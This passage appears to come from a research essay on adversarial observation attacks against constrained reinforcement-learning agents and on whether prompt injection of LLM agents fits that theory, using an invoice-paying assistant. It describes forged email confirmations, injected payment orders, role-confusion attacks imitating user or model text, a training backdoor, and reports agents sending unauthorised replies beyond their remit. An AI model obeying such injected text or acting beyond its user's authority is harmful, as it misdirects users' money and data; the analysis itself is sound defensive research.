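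A policy that meets the guarantee may earn little reward, even without an attack. Suppose the attacker can show "confirmed" whenever the truth is "not confirmed", and the assistant reacts only to the latest email. To keep its expected cost at or below 0.1, the assistant can pay at most 10% of the time when it reads a confirmation, even a genuine one. Its expected reward without an attack is then at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1, or about 0.15, compared with 0.64 before.

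### What happened to the robots

Liu and colleagues tested the attackers on three simulated robots: a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In the Run task, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that extends outside a safe region, and incurs a cost for leaving the region.

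The cost limit was 5. The adversary could shift each number in the observation by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Each result below is an average over 5 random seeds with 50 episodes each, for agents trained without an attacker.

| Task | No attack: reward, cost | Maximum-cost attack: reward, cost | Maximum-reward attack: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 0.2 | 625, 184 | 625, 184 |
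| Drone-Run | 346, 0 | 340, 79 | 359, 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 1.3 | 693, 66 | 714, 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447, 1.3 | 248, 39 | 296, 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707, 4.6 | 153, 24 | 122, 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, 4.5 | 186, 67 | 232, 81 |

Car-Run is the clearest case. The cost rose from 0.16 to about 184 in a 200-step episode, so the car was breaking a rule almost all the time. Its reward, which depends mainly on how far it travels, rose by only 11%. The car had probably learned to drive just below the speed limit, where a small push could take it over.

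Most of these agents failed under attack even though their unattacked cost was far below the limit of 5. They were therefore not the optimal policies of the theory, whose cost reaches the limit.

The maximum-reward attack raised reward in four of the six tasks. The maximum-cost attack raised it only in Car-Run, but in three other tasks reward fell by less than 2%, which an operator might well tolerate. Neither attack was stealthy in Car-Circle or Drone-Circle, and in Drone-Circle the reward collapsed.

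In the Drone-Circle task, the total cost may understate an attack's damage, because an episode that ends early stops accumulating cost. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked a policy that Liu and colleagues had released for this task. As the perturbations grew, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The total cost eventually fell even though the cost per step kept rising.

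Attacks designed to lower reward often did little harm to safety. When Liu and colleagues minimised the reward in four of the tasks, the average cost stayed below 1.2 in each. In Car-Run, for example, the reward fell to 497 and the cost was zero, since a slower car is less likely to break the speed limit.

The table also shows that the practical maximum-cost attacker falls well short of the true one, which would cause at least as much cost as any other attack. In Ant-Run the maximum-reward attack caused almost twice as much cost as the practical maximum-cost attack, and in Car-Circle more than twice as much.

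That matters for the guarantee, as the results for agents trained against the practical maximum-cost attacker show:

| Task | Unattacked reward (change from ordinary agent) | Cost under maximum-cost attack | Cost under maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 506 (−10%) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 263 (−24%) | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 615 (−12%) | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 270 (−40%) | 1.4 | 9.0 |
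| Drone-Circle | 310 (−56%) | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 122 (−35%) | 1.9 | 9.0 |

Training against an attacker helped a great deal. In Car-Run, it removed almost all of the cost incurred under attack and reduced the reward without an attack by about a tenth. Every agent kept its cost within the limit of 5 against the attacker it had trained with. But in five of the six tasks, the maximum-reward attack still pushed the average cost above 5. This is consistent with the guarantee, which requires training against the true maximum-cost attacker, because these agents had trained against an approximation.

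The alternatives generally did worse. Training on random noise left the cost under attack in Car-Run at about 184. The smoothness penalty from Zhang and colleagues reduced it to about 14 but did not help in Ant-Run. In Car-Circle, the cost with this penalty was 126 under the maximum-cost attack, compared with 39 for the ordinary agent.

Liu and colleagues also used their own attackers to choose the observations for the smoothness penalty. Some of those agents learned almost nothing, including a drone that earned a reward of 0.3 in Drone-Run. The researchers' explanation is that the maximum-reward attacker picks observations associated with high reward, and the penalty then trains the agent to act on them as it would in a less rewarding state.

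### Later attacks and defences

One way to get closer to the worst case is to stop assuming that the attack ends after each false observation. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, train a network to estimate a worst-case cost that satisfies

Q(s,a) = E[c(s,a) + γ · max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′,a′)]

Ω(s′) is the set of actions the agent might take in the next state s′ after any false observation allowed there. The maximum applies again at every later step, so the estimate assumes that the attack continues. Training then keeps this worst-case cost, rather than the ordinary expected cost, below the threshold.

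Xu and colleagues tested their agents against an attacker that builds up its perturbations from one step to the next. In Ball-Run, a similar task with a rolling ball, an agent trained against the older maximum-cost attacker had an average cost of 4.6 under that attacker and 29.3 under the new one. Their own agent, trained with a method designed for the new kind of attack, had a cost of 1.6 under it. But the difference was small in the two car tasks, and against the older attacker the older training method had the lower cost in all four tasks.

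Xu and colleagues assume the same limit on perturbations in training and testing. Fan and colleagues tested the agents from Liu and colleagues with perturbations of up to 0.10, larger than those used in training. In Car-Circle, the two adversarially trained agents had costs of about 66, compared with 97 for the ordinary agent. In Drone-Run, their costs were 108 and 210, higher than the ordinary agent's 66. The guarantee doesn't rule out such increases because it covers only the perturbation set used in training.

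The best defence in these tests was a smoothness penalty based on the maximum-cost attacker, with costs of 0.8 in Car-Circle and zero in Drone-Run. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which agents trained in apparently the same way had an average cost of 91 in Car-Circle under smaller perturbations. Fan and colleagues tested only one trained agent per defence and task, and their attack may be weaker against this defence. The regularised agents also earned less reward when they were not attacked.

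A simple safety margin also helped. In Car-Run, some agents trained with a different algorithm drove more slowly than the ordinary agent and earned 7% to 15% less reward. Their cost was zero with perturbations of up to 0.10. At 0.20, it was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary agent.

Fan and colleagues did all this without access to the agents' networks. For each agent, their attacker had 20 recordings of safe behaviour and could practise in a copy of the task. The attacker used these to estimate which states a safe agent avoids and to train a substitute agent for developing the attack. Recordings of a different safe agent worked about as well. In a driving simulator, the attack raised the constraint cost from 0.01 to about 12 while reducing the reward by only 4%.

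They also tried the attack on a small physical robot, by changing the processed camera and motion data inside its control system. The robot left its track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all 5 with random perturbations of the same maximum size.

An attacker facing a team of agents can choose how many to deceive. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the added cost that grows in proportion to the size of the perturbations, but with the square of the number of deceived agents. They suggest that deceiving more agents could therefore do more harm than deceiving the same ones more strongly, although an upper bound cannot establish this. Because the other agents can partly compensate, the attack searches for actions that remain harmful even when those agents respond as well as they can. In experiments, it caused higher costs than earlier attacks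 while largely preserving the team's reward.

All these constraints limit an average. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) instead considers agents that must never enter certain states, which is closer to what people usually mean by a £500 limit.

Some attacks on constrained agents do not rely on a false reading of the current state. *PNAct* (2025) describes a backdoor, in which the attacker interferes with training so that a particular trigger later causes unsafe behaviour. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) studies a state attack, in which the adversary's actions help determine the next state.

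## Is a prompt injection really an observation attack?

The robots in these experiments read positions and speeds from sensors, and the attacker changed those numbers. The invoice assistant reads emails instead, so the theory applies to it only if each of the theory's terms has a counterpart in the assistant's work and those counterparts behave as the theorems require.

### The translation, term by term

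| Term | Robot | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State s | Position and speed | Invoices due, money in the account, whether the user has confirmed, what the user wants |
| Observation | Sensor reading | Text that a tool returns into the context |
| Policy π | Trained network | The language model with its instructions |
| Cost c | Crossing a boundary | Paying more than £500 without confirmation |
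| Adversary ν | Someone who controls the sensor | The author of one email |
| Perturbation set B(s) | Readings within ε of the truth | Every text the author could put in that email |

Several papers from 2026 already use most of this vocabulary. In *AgentSys* (2026), the attacker can influence anything a tool returns but cannot change how the tools run or how the world moves from one state to the next. That is an observation attack by definition. *RAISED* (2026) adds more detail: the attacker chooses a string, a step, and the position in that step's observation where the string will appear. Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026), in *PIPES*, give the attacker one component f of an observation, such as the tags on a product listing. They write the result as

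õₜ = oₜ[f ← p]

which means that the attacker's text p replaces the content of f and everything else in the observation stays the same.

This notation shows how an email author differs from a hacked sensor. The robot's attacker could change every number in the reading, but only slightly, whereas the email's author can change one part of what the assistant reads as much as they like, and the rest stays true. The assistant can therefore compare the false email with the genuine ones. This may not help much against the false confirmation, because people rarely send a message to say they have *not* confirmed something.

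The email's author also usually knows less than the SA-MDP adversary. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, assume an attacker who plants the text before the agent starts and does not know exactly what the user will ask for. A worst-case bound still holds in this setting, because if the cost stays below κ against a stronger attacker with the same texts available, it also stays below κ against a weaker one.

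Most of these papers use the notation only to define the attack, and defining an attack doesn't limit the damage it can do. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) also defines a robust agent. Under its stricter definition, no perturbation in a given set can push the agent's expected reward more than ε below a reference value. The definition alone doesn't establish whether any agent meets it.

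Other authors write about beliefs instead of observations. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes injection as redirecting both an agent's behaviour and its belief updates. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, models the agent as a POMDP that keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. The attacker tries to make this belief diverge from the one the agent should hold. Mostafavi asserts that a large divergence implies a different best action, but this isn't always true. An email could leave the assistant completely wrong about a supplier's opening hours without changing what it should pay. A small change in belief can also change the best action when the decision is close.

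In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) model a conversation with a chatbot as an SA-MDP and prove lower bounds on the probability that it stays safe for k turns. The simplest bound is pᵏ, where p is the lowest probability that a single turn stays safe. If p is 0.95, ten turns stay safe with probability at least about 0.60. However, the attacker in this model is the person chatting, and the guarantee covers only messages within a few character edits of a reference message. The author of a malicious email has no reason to stay within that limit.

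No published work seems to prove the constrained results of Liu, Guo and colleagues for language model agents, so the cost row in the table is an inference from the theory of robots.

### The email really is in the inbox

An observation attack leaves the world unchanged, but a malicious email changes it. A server delivers the email, and any other program that opens the inbox will find it there. The assistant's email tool then returns exactly what the inbox contains, so the "sensor" is working correctly. On this description, the attacker has carried out a state attack rather than an observation attack.

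Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw roughly this boundary in *AgentSentry*. They count the inbox, calendar and file system as part of the external environment. Their attacker can send an email, edit a shared document or insert a database record.

Whether this is a state attack depends on what we include in the state, which the theory leaves to whoever sets up the problem. If s contains the text of every email, the attack changes s, but if s contains only the facts that the £500 rule depends on, the forged email does not change s and instead gives the assistant a false reading of it. The narrower definition suits the rule better, because the cost depends on whether the user has confirmed, not on the emails' contents.

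McMahan and colleagues proved that defence is much easier for an agent that sees the true state, at least in tasks of fixed length. Putting the emails in the state would not give an assistant this advantage. Even if it reads its inbox accurately, it still can't see whether the user has really confirmed, and the cost depends on that.

Some attacks are state attacks however we define the state. Suppose the company keeps a shared spreadsheet of approved payments, and company policy says that a payment is approved if and only if it is on the list. An attacker who adds a line changes which payments are approved, so the assistant can read the spreadsheet correctly, follow the rule and still pay the thief. A bound on observation attacks doesn't cover attacks like this, although robust reinforcement learning does study them. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for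 instance, allows attacks on any component of the MDP, from the observation function to the transitions between states.

Papers on agents use "state" in several other ways, so the term is easy to misread. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies*, the state is the task and the interaction history, so an injected email would be part of it. Kariyappa and colleagues use "state corruption" to mean that the agent gets a false picture of its environment, which is close to what robust reinforcement learning calls an observation attack.

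### False facts and false commands

The false confirmation fits the observation model well once the state contains only the facts. In one possible state, the user has confirmed and paying would be right. The attacker makes the assistant act as if it were in that state.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) uses a similar example. In an email, someone requests a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. Looking for hidden instructions in the email won't establish whether the approval happened.

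An order to send £400 to a stranger is harder to fit into the original SA-MDP, where every false observation is itself a possible state of the world, such as a wrong position for the robot. The order is an instruction to the assistant to make a different payment, not a description of another state of the invoices and accounts.

The definition of an attacked policy would still make sense if B(s) could contain any text, including orders, because it depends only on the probability of each action after each observation. But the theory also assumes that the reward and the cost are fixed before the agent starts. A robot trained to follow a circle can be wrong about its position, but no sensor reading can change its task. The invoice assistant learns its task by reading, and an attacker can write some of what it reads.

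Zhang, Bertran and colleagues measured how much this distinction matters. They built 90 test cases in which an agent does office work, maintains software or settles disputes between buyers and sellers. In one case, the platform's order record supports a refund of $899.99, and the buyer's evidence contains planted text meant to raise it to $1,074.99. Within each case, they kept the task, the attacker and the harmful outcome the same and changed only what the planted text was about, using six targets taken from the parts of a POMDP.

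The table gives average success rates across five models, with 1,343 attacks on each. The last column shows the rates for agents protected by a component that uses a language model to find and remove suspicious text from tool results.

| Target of the planted text | Version in the refund case | No defence | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Asks for the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
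| Decision rule | Misstates the refund policy | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | Predicts trouble if the refund is smaller | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | Denies that a smaller refund is possible | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Meaning of an observation | Reinterprets the recorded price | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Current state | Misstates the authorised amount | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without a defence, false facts and false commands worked about equally well. With the defence, attacks on the agent's beliefs about the current state succeeded five times as often as attacks on its objective. In a closer analysis of two of the models, the removal component completely removed 78% to 85% of the objective attacks, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated the current state or the meaning of an observation. The gap remained when the researchers rewrote the attacks to be harder to detect.

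The split into six targets only labels attacks, and no theorem depends on it, but it helps show what the SA-MDP covers. The SA-MDP covers the last two rows, which are about the facts. The others concern things that the theory holds fixed, including the decision rule, which was the most successful target when there was no defence. An attacker could tell the invoice assistant that the limit had gone up to £5,000. This misstates the constraint but doesn't alter the user's confirmation or the invoices.

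These success rates may understate how often a false confirmation would work in practice. In every test case, the user's request either contained the answer to the disputed question or named the record that did, so the agent could check the confirmation. An assistant that takes confirmations by email may have nothing to check them against.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried something similar with 4,200 pairs of work emails, where the two emails in each pair differed in a single clause. One email claimed an authority to act that the user had not given, for example under a company policy, and the other made an ordinary request. Two classifiers trained to detect prompt injection barely distinguished them. Given one email of each kind, one classifier would rank the false claim as more suspicious 43% of the time and the other 59%, where guessing gives 50%.

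The effect on an agent was smaller than this might suggest. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority and to 49.8% of the ordinary ones, a difference of about four percentage points. Most of the failures came from the model doing more than the user had asked, which it did even without a false claim.

### Putting the user's wishes into the state

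We can try to repair the theory by making what the user wants, θ, a hidden part of the state. The state is then (w, θ), where w describes the world. Reward and cost can now depend on both, so a payment the user doesn't want can carry a cost even when it is under £500. The user's request is an observation of θ. An email ordering a payment to a stranger is a false observation of θ, just as the false confirmation is a false observation of w.

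*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) provides half of this construction. In its model of language model agents, the true state can include a person's internal state, such as how much risk they will tolerate, and the agent has to infer it from text. The model has no attacker, so combining it with the SA-MDP is an inference.

The combination works in theory, but the attacker can write an email suggesting any wish, so the perturbation set now includes false evidence for every possible θ. A policy that is safe against all of these emails can't let any of them affect its estimate of what the user wants.

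Suppose the assistant receives 100 emails, each asking it to pay an invoice into a new bank account. Of these, 98 are from suppliers that have changed banks, and the user would want those payments to go to the new accounts. The other two are from thieves. If the assistant pays every invoice because 98% of the requests are genuine, it will pay both thieves, and more thieves will write once they learn that this works. To be safe however many thieves write, it has to ask the user about all 100 requests, and 98 of those questions are unnecessary.

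If emails never contained real information about what the user wants, an agent would lose nothing by ignoring them when deciding what to do. Some defences assume something close to that. *PlanGuard* (2026) treats the user's instruction as a true statement of intent and assumes that outside text should not influence the agent's decisions. But people do ask assistants to "do whatever Alice needs". *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) allows for such requests in a monitor that looks for injections. The monitor's rules treat instructions in outside text as harmless when the user's task requires them, and one suggested rule would exempt instructions in Alice's email if the user had asked the agent to read it.

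Checking whether the agent has got θ right is also hard. A simulator records a robot's exact position, so researchers can count every violation. Nobody has such a record of what a user wants, and users often don't settle the details in advance. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that people usually delegate in casual, ambiguous language.

Another complication is that the reward and cost bounds compare an attacked agent with one that sees the true state, but no agent ever sees θ. The assistant is therefore solving a POMDP even without an attacker.

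### Text that sounds like the user

The repair treats an injected command as false evidence about what the user said. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found signs that some language models process such commands in much this way.

Special tags in a model's context mark the role of each piece of text. Ye and colleagues studied five roles: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's reasoning, its replies and the output of tools. Developers train models to follow what the user writes and to treat tool output as information. The researchers wanted to know whether a model identifies roles by the tags or by how the text sounds.

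They measured this with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Ordinary training data would not work, because text with a user tag usually also sounds like something a user wrote. So they put the same passages of web text inside each of the five kinds of tag. Since the words were identical, a probe could learn to tell the roles apart only from the effect of the tags.

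They then applied the probes to user messages from 200 real conversations, in four models. With the correct tags, the probes generally identified the messages as user text. The researchers then put the same messages inside tool tags, as happens when a command arrives in a web page. The probes still gave "user" a probability between 76% and 88%, and never gave "tool" more than 20%. If the models relied on the tags, the probability of "user" should have fallen to about zero.

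To connect this with attacks, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a secret file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates, some of which attributed it to the user. In each of 1,000 attempts, before the model wrote anything, they scored how strongly it represented the command as user text. The attack's success rate rose almost steadily with this score, from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest.

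The paper also introduces an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack worked much less often when the researchers kept its argument but stopped writing it in the model's style.

These results support the view that an injected command can succeed by corrupting the model's belief about who wrote it. If the model represents the words as coming from the user, it can follow them without being willing to obey a web page. In the repaired theory, the attacker has falsified the observation of θ.

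The templates that attributed the command to the user might have worked for reasons the probes don't detect. Ye and colleagues partly answer this, because higher scores still predicted success among templates that claimed the same role. But they changed only the text, and did not test whether changing the activations directly would change the agent's behavior. The models they probed had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger models may keep roles apart better.

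Ye and colleagues also conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist" inside the model, which is a little too strong. In one model, the probability for "user" was 99.7% with the correct tags and 87.6% with tool tags, so the tags had some effect, although the style of the text mattered far more.

Role confusion also doesn't explain the false confirmation, because an assistant can correctly identify a message as an email from a third party and still believe it. Kariyappa and colleagues draw the same contrast with an example in which a user asks for the highest-rated restaurant. A dishonest restaurant rated 3.9 claims a 4.9 in its own menu tags, which beats an honest competitor's 4.5. The agent chooses the wrong restaurant while trying to do what the user asked. Perfect separation of roles would not prevent this, because the text doesn't imitate the user or give an order.

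### One email, many decisions

In the basic SA-MDP, the agent reacts only to its latest observation. A language model agent keeps what it has read, so the policy in *AttriGuard* (2026) depends on the whole history.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues separate the agent's context from the outside world, which makes it easier to see what an injection does over time. An injected email enters the context when the agent reads it and stays there in later rounds. It may have no visible effect for several steps, until the agent can send a message or make a payment and the email's text influences what it does. By then the email and the user's request are in the same context, and the payment may look like a reasonable way to carry out the request.

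Persistence can multiply the damage. Suppose an email falsely reports that the user has approved all invoices from one supplier, and ten invoices above £500 then arrive from that supplier. As in the earlier example, the assistant pays an unconfirmed invoice with probability 0.002 normally and 0.3 when it has read a false confirmation. Ignoring the discount, it makes the following number of forbidden payments on average:

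| Situation | Expected forbidden payments |
|---|---|
| No attack | 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 |
| The email affects one decision | 0.3 + 9 × 0.002 ≈ 0.32 |
| The email affects all ten decisions | 10 × 0.3 = 3 |

The attacker sent only one email in each of the two attacked cases. Liu, Guo and colleagues have a bound for an adversary who falsifies one observation and then stops, but it assumes that the agent sees the truth from then on. A persistent email breaks this assumption, so the bound for an adversary who falsifies every observation fits these cases more closely.

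One way to deal with memory is to make the context part of the state. The policy then needs no separate memory, because the current state contains everything it has read. Wang and colleagues and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies* both define the state roughly this way. But under this definition an injected email changes the state, so the injection is again a state attack, and the SA-MDP bounds assume that the adversary does not change the state.

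The conversation model of Liu, Chong and colleagues has this feature. They call it an SA-MDP, but each message the attacker writes helps determine the next state of the conversation. They handle this in their proofs by bounding the chance that the conversation moves into an unsafe state.

Kaplowitz and colleagues studied a version of the SA-MDP in which the agent's policy can use its whole history. This version is a better starting point because it still distinguishes the world from what the agent has seen, and it allows an old observation to affect a new action. However, it requires the agent's response to stay stable across whole histories instead of single readings.

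Memory can also help the defender, as it helped Sun and Zheng's agents. The user's original request and the genuine emails stay in the context along with the injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents were more vulnerable to requests outside their remit when they had no record of earlier interactions to compare them with. They also warn that an attacker who can influence those early interactions could use them to prepare a later attack.

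### Robustness failure or failed separation?

Prompt injection is commonly described either as a robustness failure, in which the agent reacts badly to a false input, or as a failure to separate instructions from data. The difference matters because the first calls for making the agent depend less on any single input, while the second calls for reliably preventing it from treating email text as instructions.

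The case for separation is strongest for commands. We don't need to check any facts to know that the assistant should ignore a thief's request for £400. A conventional invoicing program is safe from such requests without being robust in any statistical sense. The role-confusion results also point this way, since the separation largely disappeared in the models that Ye and colleagues probed.

But a perfect separation would still leave the false facts, and labeling text by its source doesn't solve this by itself. *RAISED* labels every token as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool, so a genuine email confirmation and a forged one would both be labeled "tool". *AgentDrift* (2026) has the same difficulty in its collection of attacked agent runs, because legitimate and malicious text are strings in the same field and can't be distinguished by origin.

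The robustness account handles false facts naturally, and it measures harm by what happens in the world. It is much less helpful for specifying what the attacker can write. A sensor's margin of error determines B(s), but for an inbox, B(s) contains nearly every possible email, and an agent that is robust to all of them may have to ignore its email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that any fixed policy must either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests.

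Zhang, Bertran and colleagues propose a definition based on authority, which cuts across both accounts. Planted text is an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. It doesn't matter whether the text is a command or a claim. If the source does have that authority and lies, they call it misinformation. Kariyappa and colleagues use a similar test, and they count a claim as a violation even if it happens to be true. Four emails to the invoice assistant show where truth and authority come apart:

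| Email | Gives a false picture of the facts? | Exceeds the sender's authority? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger falsely reports that the user has confirmed | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger correctly reports that the user has confirmed | No | Yes |
| A stranger orders a payment and makes no false claim | No | Yes |
| A supplier bills for more hours than it worked | Yes | No |

The observation model without θ covers the two emails that misrepresent the facts, and a rule about authority covers the three from strangers, but neither covers all four. The dishonest supplier would also be a problem for a human bookkeeper.

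A practical advantage of authority is that the developer can decide it in advance. If the assistant accepts confirmations only through the chat window, no email has the authority to confirm a payment. The false confirmation then becomes a separation problem, which the developer can address without estimating how many emails are lies. But the user can no longer approve a payment by replying to an email, even genuinely.

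## Which guarantees survive when the observation is text?

If the state contains only the facts behind the £500 rule, a forged email counts as a false reading of those facts. Some theorems about corrupted observations then apply to the invoice assistant unchanged, because they require only a list of the texts an attacker might send. Others help only if the attacker's changes are small or the agent's behaviour changes slowly as its input changes, and a useful assistant can't meet those conditions.

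### Results that need only a list of emails

Zhang and colleagues usually treat the perturbation set B(s) as a set of states near the true state, but their proofs use only the probabilities of the agent's actions after each false observation, not how near that observation is to the true state. The same is true of most of the results about constraints. The last column of this table is an inference from those proofs.

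| Result | What it requires | With emails as observations |
|---|---|---|
| A worst attack on a fixed policy exists | A finite list of emails for each state | Holds |
| In some problems, no policy is best from every start | One example | Holds, but an inbox may not be such a problem |
| Finding a near-optimal defence is NP-hard | Observation attacks | Holds for the hardest cases |
| Every tempting policy breaks the constraint | The definitions | Holds |
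| A policy that is safe under the true maximum-cost attack is safe under every other allowed attack | The exact worst attack | Holds, but nobody can find that attack |
| Lost reward is at most α times the total variation distance | A small distance, if the bound is to be useful | Holds, but usually gives no information |
| Lε limits the added cost | A smooth policy and small changes | The conditions fail |

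A theorem can hold for text and still be of little practical use, because nobody can check every possible text to find the worst one. An email of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. Liu and colleagues searched for false sensor readings by following gradients through the robot's network, which works because readings, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts. A developer can look for harmful emails by trial and error, but the worst one found gives only a lower limit on the worst-case harm, and a safety guarantee needs an upper limit.

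Zhang and colleagues also assume that the adversary looks only at the current state and never changes its method. Against a fixed policy without memory, such an adversary can do as well as any other, because its problem is an ordinary MDP, where remembering the past brings no advantage. Analyzing an agent that remembers earlier emails requires the history-based version from Kaplowitz and colleagues.

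Text also makes the theorems about successful attacks easier to apply. Liu and colleagues' result on the maximum-reward attacker requires a perturbation set large enough for the attacker to raise the reward. A sensor's margin of error may be too small for that, but an attacker who can write anything in an email has far more perturbations to choose from.

### One word can rightly change the action

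The cost bounds from Liu and colleagues need a distance between observations. Suppose we count the words we must add, remove or replace to turn one email into another. "The user has confirmed" and "The user has not confirmed" are then one word apart. A good assistant pays after reading the first and asks the user after reading the second, so the total variation distance between its two responses is 1. The Lipschitz constant L must therefore be at least 1 per word.

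Whatever measure of distance we use, Lε can't be smaller than the largest change in behaviour that the attacker can cause. If we compared emails by their meaning, these two would be far apart, and L could be small. But the attacker can send an email with exactly the wording of a genuine confirmation. The range ε then has to cover the whole gap between "confirmed" and "not confirmed", so Lε is again at least 1.

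Lε can realistically be small for a robot because a one-millimetre error in a position reading rarely requires a completely different action. Nothing similar in language limits how much an extra paragraph of text can change a language model agent's action.

### What the bounds give in numbers

We can work out how small these quantities would have to be. Let γ be 0.9 and let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that the total reward is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The published formula from Zhang and colleagues gives

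α = 2[1 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9)²] = 182

The bound on lost reward is therefore uninformative once the total variation distance is above 10/182, or about 0.055, because it then exceeds 10, the most an agent can lose. With the corrected constant, α is 200 and the threshold falls to 0.05. The false confirmation changed the assistant's probability of paying by 0.298, and at that distance the published bound is about 54.

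The bound on cost is stricter still. Take a maximum cost of 1 per step, a highest probability of 0.1 for entering an unsafe state, and κ = 0. Writing x for Lε, the formula from Liu and colleagues becomes

V_c(π∘ν) ≤ 2x(10 + 360x)(0.1 + 9) = 182x + 6,552x²

At this discount factor, no agent can incur more than ten steps' worth of maximum cost, so the bound is uninformative once x is above about 0.028, where it exceeds that total. If no action leads to an unsafe state more than 10% of the time, the expected cost is at most 0.1 per step and 1 in total, and the bound exceeds this lower total once x is above about 0.0047.

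If changing one word never shifted an assistant's action probabilities by more than 0.0047, it would take at least 213 changed words to move the assistant from certainly asking to certainly paying, which is more words than many emails confirming a payment contain.

Part of the trouble is that the proof is loose. A standard coupling argument gives a tighter limit in this example. Imagine the attacked assistant and an unattacked one side by side, starting in the same state and with the same luck. At each step they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − x. Until their actions first differ, they have the same history and the same costs, which are zero because κ = 0. By step t, counting from zero, they have diverged with probability at most 1 − (1 − x)ᵗ⁺¹. After that, the attacked assistant's expected cost is at most 0.1 per step. Adding up the discounted steps gives a limit of

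0.1 × [10 − (1 − x)/(1 − 0.9(1 − x))]

| x = Lε | Bound from Liu and colleagues | Coupling argument | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.0047 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.028 | 10.2 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 0.298 | 636 | 0.81 | 1 |

A better proof lowers the limit a lot when x is small, but only slightly for the false confirmation, where the limit is still 81% of the highest possible cost. Better mathematics alone won't produce a useful guarantee for this assistant, because its behaviour changes a lot under attack.

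The expected cost of a single decision can't rise by more than the total variation distance. The assistant's expected cost starts at 0.002 and the threshold is 0.01, so a distance of 0.008 would be safe. Guaranteeing that distance would require that no email an attacker could send raises the probability of an unconfirmed payment by more than 0.8 percentage points, including an email that looks exactly like a genuine confirmation.

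### A hard rule and a limit on the average

A hard rule is one that no run may break. A CMDP with κ above zero gives a much weaker guarantee. If the assistant makes 100 independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of a forbidden payment, the chance of at least one forbidden payment is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.9, a forbidden payment at step 44 adds only 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097 to the total, so an assistant that was certain to break the rule at that step, and at no other, would satisfy the limit κ = 0.01.

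Setting κ = 0 removes both problems, but a smoothness bound cannot show that an attacked agent meets this threshold, because the bound stays above zero unless the agent ignores everything the attacker can change. A proof of a hard rule has to show that the forbidden action is impossible after every possible email. One way to ensure this is to remove the agent's ability to take the action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked guarantee for agents that permanently lose the relevant tools before they can act on untrusted content. The guarantee covers data leaks but not misdirected payments.

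With κ = 0.1, an assistant that judged each email by its text alone could pay on at most 10% of the confirmations it read, even when they were genuine. Under the hard rule the limit is zero, so the assistant can never pay an invoice above £500.

This is a small, exact case of the trade-off Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe between stopping attacks and allowing legitimate requests. They extend the argument to emails whose sender and authority the agent has identified correctly. An email might ask the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming serves the user if that is true, but the same email is an attack if it is false, and the agent may have no evidence at that moment to tell which.

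### Voting over damaged copies

Another approach is to build smoothness into the system, whatever the model inside it does. Randomised smoothing, a method from image recognition, works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and damage each one at random.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Return the answer that wins the vote.

An attacker's small change to the input barely alters the mix of damaged copies, so it can't change many votes. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard result for images, where the damage is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the copies gets the winning answer, no change to the image smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can overturn the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p = 0.99, this certified radius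 is about 2.3σ. The certificate depends on a limit on the size of the change, but needs no assumption about the classifier's internals or the attacker's method.

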